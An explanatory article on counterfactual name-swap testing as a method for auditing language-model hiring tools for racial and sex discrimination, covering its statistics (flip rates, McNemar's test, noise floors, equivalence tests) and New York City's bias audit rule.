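# Counterfactual swap testing as an audit method for deployed language models

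## What is a swap test, and what is an audit supposed to show?

A counterfactual swap test, or swap test, checks an automated decision system for discrimination. A tester gives the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of a legally protected trait, such as race or sex, and compares the two decisions. Most work on swap tests concerns hiring, because employers have begun to screen job applications with large language models, which are AI systems that read and produce text. New York City and the European Union now require some form of checking for such tools, and American courts have begun to hear claims about them. Whether a swap test is the right check depends on what it can show and what the check is for.

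Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test in about its simplest form. They told a language model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a real advertisement for an entry-level job and one invented candidate, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone interview. Then they repeated the test with the same school, grades and past employers but a different name, such as Lakisha Washington instead of Emily Walsh.

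The two versions of the candidate form a matched pair. If the model answers yes to one and no to the other, the pair is a flip. Only the name differs, so it must have caused the flip unless the model's randomness did. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same application under the same name can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Gao and colleagues turned this randomness off. A tester who cannot do that has to measure how often the answer changes when the name stays the same before attributing a flip to the name.

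Even a clean flip shows only that the name mattered for this candidate, this job and this wording of the instructions. The next pair may flip the other way. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) documents such a case, in which changing the name on a résumé changed the model's score but in no consistent direction. That is arbitrary, and arguably unfair to anyone whose score drops as a result, but no group loses overall. To show that a system disfavours a group, a tester needs to run many pairs and compare the flips in each direction. The usual summary is the callback gap, the difference in percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

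### The field experiments behind the method

Social scientists were testing human employers in this way long before language models existed. In early studies, they sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same job in person. Researchers matched the actors on height, dialect, dress and hairstyle, but two people still differ in ways an interviewer can notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the expected result. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by sending real employers matched fictitious applications, with the name varied, instead of actors.

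The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, half with White-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many people did not identify them as Black.

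Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. Applicants with White names therefore had a callback rate 3.20 percentage points, or 50 percent, higher. Eight extra years of work experience would have raised the rate by about as much. In response to single advertisements, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody, while about 8.4 percent favoured the White applicants and 3.5 percent the Black ones. Flips went both ways here too, so the evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between them.

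Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large companies, up to eight per vacancy, and recorded whether the company made contact within 30 days. It did so for 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. The authors' headline estimate of the gap is 2.1 points. (Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points for the same experiment, describing it as the gap within employer and occupation; 2.1 is the figure in the original's abstract.)

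The 2.1-point gap is only 9 percent of the Black contact rate, compared with 50 percent in the 2004 study. Much of that difference arises because the large companies contacted about a quarter of all applicants, while the advertisers in Boston and Chicago called back about one in twelve, so a gap of similar size in points is a much smaller proportion. Anyone who reports a swap test has the same choice between points and proportions, and it can make one finding look alarming or trivial.

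In both experiments, the researchers assigned names at random across many different résumés and relied on the differences between résumés averaging out, because an employer would have noticed the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model that handles each application separately has no memory of the earlier one, so a tester can see both answers for the same candidate. In this respect the swap test is the cleaner experiment. However, it measures the behaviour of whatever software the tester has access to, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan measured what firms did with actual vacancies.

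Both methods are also open to doubt about what names signal. As *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) puts it, "A name rarely points to one clean attribute." Lakisha may suggest a social class as well as a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for a class effect by comparing callbacks for each name with the average education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues could not detect differences between individual first names once they had grouped them by race and sex. Those checks concern human readers. To test models, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked them to state the race and gender of each invented applicant, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. The models evidently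 pick up the intended race and gender, but it is harder to establish whether they infer anything else from the names.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law separates two kinds of discrimination, and a swap test bears on them very differently. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Kline and colleagues mention a 2019 lawsuit in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, alleged that staff at two shops of a retail chain had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. That same year, the EEOC sued a trucking company that gave applicants a physical abilities test without regard to sex, alleging that the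 test disproportionately screened out women. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

A swap test looks for disparate treatment. If changing only the name changes the answer, the system has treated two otherwise identical applicants differently, and the motive hardly matters. Kline and colleagues note that an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race, whatever the employer's beliefs.

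Disparate impact concerns group outcomes and is usually measured by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are moved forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women reach the interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the practice needs explaining.

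The four-fifths rule is meant for a firm's real applicants, but it can also be applied to the two field experiments. The 2004 callback rates give a ratio of 6.45 / 9.65, or 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold. The 2022 rates give 23.0 / 25.1, or 0.92, well above it, even though the gap is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. A system can therefore pass the rule even when there is clear evidence, across thousands of decisions, that it treats people differently by name.

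A low impact ratio among real applicants may reflect a biased system or a difference in qualifications, and the ratio alone cannot show which. Gaebler and colleagues faced this problem when they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but worse when a 4 also counted. The estimates were imprecise and did not show whether the model or the pool of applicants was responsible. The researchers therefore ran a swap test, which makes the qualifications equal by design.

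The legal standing of the rule is unsettled. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. For decades a person claiming disparate impact had to show that a specific policy had caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the claimant then had to point to a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, as Knappenberger (2026) reported for Courthouse News in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. By October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's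 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Impact ratios will still be calculated if the guidelines are rescinded, because New York City's rule on hiring tools separately requires their publication.

### From the bare model to the hiring decision

Gao and colleagues ran a simple test in which they put a question directly to a language model, but few applicants will ever encounter a model that way. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model, a vendor builds a hiring product on top of it, and a deployer, usually the employer, buys the product and uses it to make decisions. (The EU's AI Act calls the vendor a provider.) One firm may fill two of these roles, for instance when an employer writes its own screening tool.

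Every step can change the outcome. The vendor writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each application, and the employer supplies the criteria for the job. In Gaebler and colleagues' demonstration pipeline, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. It had to summarise the candidate's qualifications before giving its scores, and a cut-off then turned the score into a decision. In the Texas figures, moving the cut-off by one point changed which group came out ahead.

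Other products retrieve and rank applications. Yashwant and colleagues, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a pipeline meant to resemble these products. A language model first puts each résumé into a standard structure. A second model converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system ranks candidates by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Only the candidates at the top of the list go forward, so the researchers measure both whether a swap changes a candidate's score or rank and whether it moves the candidate across the cut-off. If ten people make the shortlist, a candidate who drops from third place to sixth still gets an interview, but one who drops from tenth to eleventh does not.

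A recruiter usually then reviews the ranking and may follow or overrule it. A test that stops at the software's output does not measure what the recruiter does. The field experiments had a similar limitation, since they measured first contact and could not follow anyone to a job offer.

A developer's clean result on the bare model is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, and a vendor's result on the product may not carry over to an employer with other criteria and another cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each application of a language model needs its own audit. But the employer, who is best placed to test the finished system, may know least about the model inside it. It is also unsettled who is responsible for the outcome. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the vendor Workday must face class-action claims that its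 screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Three uses for an audit

Regulators increasingly demand audits of AI systems, but Gaebler and colleagues observe that what it means to audit one "often remains vague". This is partly because people want audits for different purposes.

A firm may only want to find and fix problems in its own tool, or an agency may want to know where to look. A test can produce some false alarms and still serve these purposes. Kline and colleagues used their data to name 23 companies as likely discriminators against Black applicants, with a method that should wrongly name about one of the 23. Such a list would be very useful to an agency choosing whom to investigate.

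When a firm uses an audit to prove compliance to an authority, the authority or the law behind it specifies what to measure and on whose data. A firm that measures something else has not complied, however good its test. Whether the rule accepts a swap test therefore matters more than whether the test is informative.

In a dispute, a rejected applicant and an employer argue over what this particular system did, and each has good reason to challenge the other's test. Kline and colleagues doubt that the statistics from a correspondence audit would win a disparate treatment claim on their own, but think they could help build a case or lead investigators to decisive evidence. An employer could likewise offer a result showing equal treatment in its defence, but would probably need more, because the test may have missed bias at a later stage or among applicants with other qualifications. One of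 the 23 companies is expected to be on the list by mistake. That is harmless when the list is used to find leads, but in a dispute each company would claim to be the mistake.

The same matched pairs can therefore be good enough for one use and irrelevant to another. Which of these uses can a swap test serve, and under which law?

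## How is a swap test of a language model built and scored?

Anyone who relies on a swap test for a legal purpose has to be able to defend how they got the result. To run one, a tester writes candidate profiles, chooses names, combines the two, puts a question to the model, repeats it and analyses the answers. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes every step for a public set of test cases covering hiring, lending and medical triage. It also reports mistakes in its earlier drafts, one of which had made pure noise look like bias.

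### Profiles and names

A test starts from base profiles, descriptions of candidates that give no hint of race, sex or any other protected trait. Morla and colleagues produced 48 of them, each 40 to 75 words long: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. They left out names, pronouns, ages and places, along with any employer or school that would suggest a group. A program then searched the texts for leftovers, and the researchers checked each hit by hand. (One hit was the phrase "40-year-old", which described a parking structure.)

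The profiles also need the right level of difficulty. A candidate everyone would interview gets a yes under any name, so a test full of such candidates would find no bias even in a biased model. In the hiring cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku advanced 99.3 percent of the clearly strong candidates, 0.2 percent of the clearly weak ones and 50.7 percent of the borderline ones, and only the borderline group left much room for a name to matter. The same model approved 93.8 percent of the borderline loan applicants, so a low flip rate in lending would have been weak evidence that it was unbiased.

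Some testers start from real résumés instead. For *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 300 from healthcare, finance and construction and removed names and gender clues by hand. Others have a language model write the résumés, which is much cheaper. Yashwant and colleagues warn that if one model writes both the base résumé and the altered version, it may change the apparent qualifications along with the trait's marker. They therefore separate the two steps, and they recommend scoring with a model from a different family, in case a model scores its own prose higher. They also include unqualified candidates, because a name that gets a weak applicant shortlisted is as much a failure as one that keeps a strong applicant out.

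Because a name can suggest class or citizenship as well as race, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, argue for using names that researchers have already tested on people. Morla and colleagues used thirty names, five for each combination of sex and race (White, Black or Hispanic). Ten volunteers and four language models rated each name without a profile attached, and both groups identified the intended race every time. Wang and colleagues avoided names and instead added the line "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" to each résumé. They also kept a third version without the line, which lets a tester see whether one sex gains or the other loses.

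Ideally, every profile appears under every name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, combined 12 profiles with 40 names, giving 480 applications each for hiring, lending and triage. In a smaller side experiment on reworded instructions, their schedule for assigning names kept giving each application the same few, and the Black names happened to fall on weaker applications. This mixed the effect of the name with the effect of the qualifications, which a swap test is supposed to separate. Under the original wording, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, against 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but it shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

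### Three ways to put the question

A tester can ask the model for a yes or no, a score or a ranking. A yes or no is closest to what an applicant experiences, and the results can be summarised in two ways. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs whose two members receive different decisions. The callback gap is the share of pairs that favour one group minus the share that favour the other. If 8 pairs in 100 flip, 5 in favour of the White name and 3 in favour of the Black one, the flip rate is 8 percent and the callback gap is 2 percentage points.

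Scores can reveal shifts too small to change a decision. A candidate who gets 74 under one name and 71 under another may be interviewed either way, but a consistent three-point penalty would matter at a stricter cut-off. The score difference is the average, over all pairs, of the score under one name minus the score under the other. Each difference keeps its sign because averaging absolute differences would count random variation as a difference, and the result would be zero only if the model gave identical scores in every pair.

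Rankings are harder to build. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models four copies of the same application under different names, with ties allowed, the models tied all four every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. The researchers therefore put four applications of different quality in each bundle and rotated the names, so that over many bundles each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. Because models often refuse to choose between groups, Wang and colleagues had the model score each version separately from 0 to 10, then worked out the ranking from the scores.

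### Are the flips lopsided? McNemar's test

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 matched pairs through GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023. In 953 pairs the model said yes only to the candidate with the White name, and in 443 it said yes only to the one with the Black name. The other 22,628 pairs received the same answer twice. Those pairs add equally to both groups' callback rates, so they drop out of the difference:

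callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The flip rate is 1,396 / 24,024, or 5.8 percent. If the name made no difference, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. About 698 flips would then go each way, with a typical deviation of about 19. The actual count in one direction is 953, and the excess of 255 is more than 13 times the typical deviation.

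McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, turns this reasoning into a single number. With b flips in one direction and c in the other,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. The −1 is a correction that makes the test a little more conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, a comparison of the test's variants, found that this correction considerably reduces the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. The correction makes no practical difference with 1,396 flips, but it might with 20 or 30, and a tester would then do better to leave it out or use the mid-p variant.

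Small audits have a more basic problem, which is that they produce too few flips. At the same flip rate, 100 pairs would produce about six. If the name had no effect, six flips would still split five to one or more unevenly over a fifth of the time, so such a split is weak evidence that the name matters.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, and they have a formula for the number of pairs. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a clinical study from Nairobi, used it to plan its sample:

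n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − g²)]² / g²

Here p is the expected flip rate and g is the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, both as proportions. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size g. With GPT-3.5's flip rate of 5.8 percent and a gap of 2 percentage points, the formula gives [1.96 × 0.241 + 0.84 × 0.240]² / 0.0004, or about 1,100 pairs. For a gap of half a percentage point, it gives about 18,000 pairs.

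| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 5.8% flip | Pairs needed if 15% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,140 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 4,550 | 11,800 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 47,100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. A model whose answers flip more often also needs more pairs, because the extra flips go in both directions and make the imbalance harder to detect. Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect a gap of a little under half a point in GPT-3.5. An employer who tests a tool on a few hundred résumés can expect to detect only a large bias.

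### Clusters and multiple comparisons

The formula and the test both assume that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 job advertisements, and if something in an advertisement led the model to prefer White names, all four pairs might flip the same way. In the extreme case, the study would have 6,006 independent observations instead of 24,024, and the ordinary test would make the result look much more certain than it is.

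The remedy is to treat the advertisement as the unit of analysis. The researchers drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their list, with repeats allowed, kept the four pairs from each advertisement together, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. For GPT-3.5, the range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, well above zero, so the finding holds.

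One study tested fourteen models. At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing fourteen unbiased models would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036, and under it the apparent gaps in two models were no longer significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses this procedure because it reports 330 tests, one for each combination of eleven models, ten kinds of decision and three kinds of swap.

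Whoever runs the audit has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons, and the choice can change the result. Morla and colleagues reported four significant findings after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They also reported that there would have been six under the wording of their original plan, which would have counted some overlapping data twice, and three under a stricter correction. If a vendor reported only the most convenient number, readers would have no way of knowing that other choices gave different results.

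### The noise floor

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many flips come from randomness alone by giving a model the same 16 invented patients ten times and recording six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Across all pairs of runs, the decisions of a model reported as Claude Haiku 4.5 differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. This rate, the noise floor, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models, with no pattern by vendor or size.

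A model's floor is the rate at which it contradicts itself on identical prompts. Testers can often reduce it by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. That eliminated the disagreements for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. But a model accessed over the internet still contradicted itself in 22 of 960 comparisons at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches, and an outside auditor cannot control the make-up of a batch, which can change the rounding in the calculations. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39 percent of Haiku's floor, but the employer may not use majority voting, in which case the tester is auditing a different system from the one in use.

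A flip rate no higher than the floor does not by itself show that a model is fair, though Basu and Chakraborty reasoned roughly that way. They estimated a floor of about 5 percent from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Swapping names or other demographic details flipped at most 4.7 percent of decisions in any of their ten domains, and they took this to imply that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective.

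Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically why this does not follow. Suppose a model says yes to one borderline candidate 60 percent of the time under a White name and 50 percent of the time under a Black name, which is a serious disadvantage. If the tester runs each version once, the chance of each kind of flip is:

- yes to the White name only: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent
- yes to the Black name only: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent

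The expected flip rate is 50 percent. But two runs under the same name would also disagree 48 percent of the time for the White name and 50 percent for the Black one, an average of 49. A ten-point bias has raised the flip rate by a single point. In general,

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes, here 0.1, so that δ² is 0.01. Squaring makes a small bias nearly invisible in the flip rate. The callback gap, 30 minus 20, shows all ten points.

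McNemar's test remains valid for a noisy model, even with one run per version, because pure noise produces flips in both directions equally often. The test requires independent pairs, and it can miss biases that cancel out, such as a preference for White names in one job and Black names in another. A tester has to run each version many times to draw conclusions about an individual candidate, because a large change in one score may be due to the model's instability. *Bias in the Tails*, a study of résumé summaries, examined cases in which a new name shifted a score by a large amount. In 72 to 88 percent of them, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, had also shifted the score by a large amount. The overlap would have been about 20 percent if the two kinds of instability were unrelated.

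### Six groups and one misleading ratio

A subtler mistake can occur when a test has more than two versions of each profile. Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names, one for each combination of race and sex, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft, they divided this gap by the typical difference between two runs of the same input, got about 2.4, and interpreted that as substantial bias.

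The expected gap between the highest and lowest draws grows with the number of draws, even without bias. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected difference between two draws is 1.128σ and the expected spread across six is 2.534σ, which is 2.25 times as large. A perfectly unbiased model would have scored about 2.25 on this measure, so nearly all of the 2.4 was an artefact.

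Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if the tester counts how often at least one of the six versions gets a different answer from the others. If a candidate gets a yes 10 percent of the time regardless of name, two runs will differ 18 percent of the time, but at least one of six runs will differ from the others 47 percent of the time.

The correction compares the spread across six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise from repeated calls to the same model, which avoids assuming that it is normally distributed. They could calculate the ratio of group spread to noise for 40 results. Before the correction, 32 of these exceeded the noise floor, and afterwards 10 did. Several of the 10 came from a model that gave almost the same output on every call, so the floor was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

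Like a flip rate, a spread doesn't show which groups scored higher, so they also tested whether the same groups kept coming out ahead. Within each profile they randomly shuffled the six group labels, recalculated each group's average score, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the real gap between the highest and lowest group averages is larger than nearly all of the shuffled gaps, the names probably affect the scores.

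The final study covered 7,909 decisions by four models, Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models decided under up to five kinds of instruction, ranging from deciding directly to simulating a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Of the 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction, four showed a consistent ordering of the groups after correction for multiple comparisons. All four were in hiring, and the names of White men scored lowest in each. The gap between the top and bottom groups was 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100, and the variation between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times the variation between runs. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50.0 percent of White men and 64.6 percent of Black women, an impact ratio of 0.77, just below the four-fifths threshold.

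The effect is small, and its direction is less certain than it looks. White men came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 the researchers added. The researchers had no reason to single out White men before seeing the data, so the relevant figure is the chance that any one group comes last in both halves, which is one in six. They reported one in 36, which would be right only for a group named in advance. They do say they would expect a replication to overturn the direction more than any other finding.

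### When a test finds nothing

A null result may mean that the model is fair or that the test is weak. To guard against a weak test, testers can use a planted control, a known bias they insert to see whether the analysis finds it. Morla and colleagues replaced the real model with a dummy that took 25 points off every Black woman's score. Their software had to report a disparity for this dummy and none for a second dummy that ignored names. Passing both checks shows that the software works, but not that the test can find subtle bias, since the planted penalty was roughly ten times as large as the gaps the team measured in real models.

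Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of several sizes in their triage rankings, measured in places on a list of four:

| Planted bias | Bias recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The analysis reliably detected a bias of a quarter of a place. But the researchers wanted to know whether models show a bias of 0.067 places, the size an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid, and the analysis could not distinguish planted biases of that size from zero.

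The first hiring result shows why "no significant difference" does not establish that a model is unbiased. The estimated difference between Black and White names was 0.03 places, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.20. The difference is not significant, but a bias of 0.067 in either direction falls well within the interval. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption, so a model can pass simply because the study was small or noisy.

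In an equivalence test, the tester fixes a margin beforehand and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero. The tester can reject this assumption only if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 places and collected 12,000 more ranked hiring applications. This narrowed the interval, and they could conclude that any difference was smaller than 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. For lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they can neither claim nor exclude a bias of the published size in those two areas.

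A difference can pass an equivalence test without being zero. In the same study, models rated hiring applications 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale under Black names than under White ones. That difference was narrowly significant on its own, but not after correction for multiple comparisons. It was also within the 0.090-point margin that the researchers had set for ratings. They based both margins on the size of an earlier finding. Nobody had worked out how large a difference would harm applicants, and a regulator would have to settle that before using such a test.

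### Changing a name and changing a person

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses "counterfactual" in a stricter sense than the term "counterfactual swap test" does. It calls a decision fair to an individual if the decision is the same in the actual world and in one where that person belonged to a different demographic group. A different name is only a small part of what would be different in such a world.

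*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the formal version, which needs a causal model made up of unobserved background factors, each person's observed features (including the protected trait), and equations that state how each feature depends on the others. To evaluate a decision, an auditor infers the background factors from the person's actual record, changes the trait, and uses the equations to recalculate every feature the trait influences. The auditor then runs the decision system on the recalculated record.

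Suppose a woman has a three-year career gap because she was looking after her children. A swap test replaces her name with a man's but keeps the gap. A language model that marks down career gaps gives both versions the same low score, so the test records no flip. In a causal model where sex influences who stays at home, changing her sex may also remove the gap. The male version then scores higher, and the system fails counterfactual fairness.

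Researchers disagree about how closely a swap test matches counterfactual fairness. Yashwant and colleagues say that matched résumés directly implement the change that Kusner and colleagues had in mind. Morla and colleagues explicitly make no such claim for their own name swaps, and Bellibatlu and colleagues say that a name swap tests only whether the model's decision stays the same when a string of text changes. The more cautious view is right, because counterfactual fairness holds fixed only what the protected trait does not influence, while a swap test holds fixed everything except the name.

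Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that an auditor can run the narrower test by querying the system, without a model of how the data came about. The causal version needs such a model, as well as judgements on which reasonable people differ. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how close they are to the actual one. For example, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool because they disagree about whether an applicant born into another racial group would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same university.

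## Can a swap test satisfy New York City's bias audit rule?

New York City avoids arguments about counterfactuals by telling auditors which ratio to calculate and which data to use. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced the law since July 2023.

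A swap test can satisfy New York City's bias audit rule only when there is too little data from real use of the tool. The ratio the employer must publish will usually be close to 1, even if the tool treats people differently based on their names.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* defines that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's decision. An earlier draft would also have covered output used to modify such a conclusion.

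Whether the law covers a recruiter who pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot depends on what she asks for and how she uses the answer, even though the chatbot's response to a name could be identical in each case. If she asks for a ranking and interviews the top ten, the law applies because she relies on the output alone. If she asks for a score and gives it the same weight as work history and the cover letter, the law does not apply, even though the score may decide who gets a call. If she asks only for a summary of each candidate's strengths, there may be no score, tag, recommendation or ranking for the law to cover.

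An employer covered by the law needs an audit for any stage of screening, including an early one, but not for searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, and they need not notify the city if they conclude that it doesn't.

### What the auditor has to calculate

The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor, which rules out anyone who helped develop the tool or has a material financial interest in either firm. A vendor may arrange the audit, and several employers may share it, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit is done.

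For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The groups are the two sexes and seven race or ethnicity categories that employers already report to the EEOC, so the combined table has fourteen rows. The calculations omit age and disability. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite earlier research that traced this omission, and the narrow definition of a covered tool, to industry lobbying.

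The notice includes a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.98, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, for Black applicants. Only the combined table has a ratio below four-fifths. In that table, 7 of 17 Native American women go forward, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more had gone forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because this group makes up less than 2 percent of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

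Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio compares those shares.

No ratio counts as failing the audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP based the calculation on federal guidelines that Washington is now retreating from, but the formula is written into the city's own rule and does not depend on them.

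### When the auditor may use test data

The rule divides audit data into historical data, which are records of a tool's use on real candidates, and test data, which are everything else. Invented candidates are therefore test data. Real résumés with altered names presumably are too, since the tool never assessed them in that form during actual hiring.

An audit must use historical data unless there is too little of it for a "statistically significant" audit. If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why historical data was not used and how the test data was produced.

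1. An employer is about to use a tool for the first time. It may rely on an audit based on other employers' records or on test data, so a swap test is acceptable.
2. An employment agency has used a tool for six months, relying on an audit with test data that is now ten months old. When that audit turns a year old, the agency needs a new one, and its own six months of records are too few. It may add them to other employers' records, or it may rely on test data again. A second swap test would do.
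3. An employer has used a tool for three years and has enough records. It may use those records alone or combine them with other employers', but it may not rely on test data. A swap test cannot satisfy the rule here, however well the auditor designs it.

The third employer needs the audit of historical data, but it can also commission a swap test, because the prescribed calculations are only a minimum.

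The line between the second and third examples is vague. Statistical significance is a property of a result, so even a large set of records from an unbiased tool may contain no significant difference. The clause presumably requires enough data to detect a difference if one exists. DCWP has set no standard and leaves the judgement to the auditor.

That leaves auditors a lot of discretion. Suppose an auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a selection rate of 40 percent in one group against 50 percent in another, an impact ratio of 0.8. The usual formula for comparing two proportions requires about 390 applicants in each group. The notice's example has more than 1,000 men and 1,000 women but only 17 Native American women, enough to compare the sexes but far too few to assess that last group. An auditor who required adequate numbers in all fourteen combined groups would hardly ever find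 the records sufficient and could justify using test data year after year, while one who looked only at men and women would soon have to use the records.

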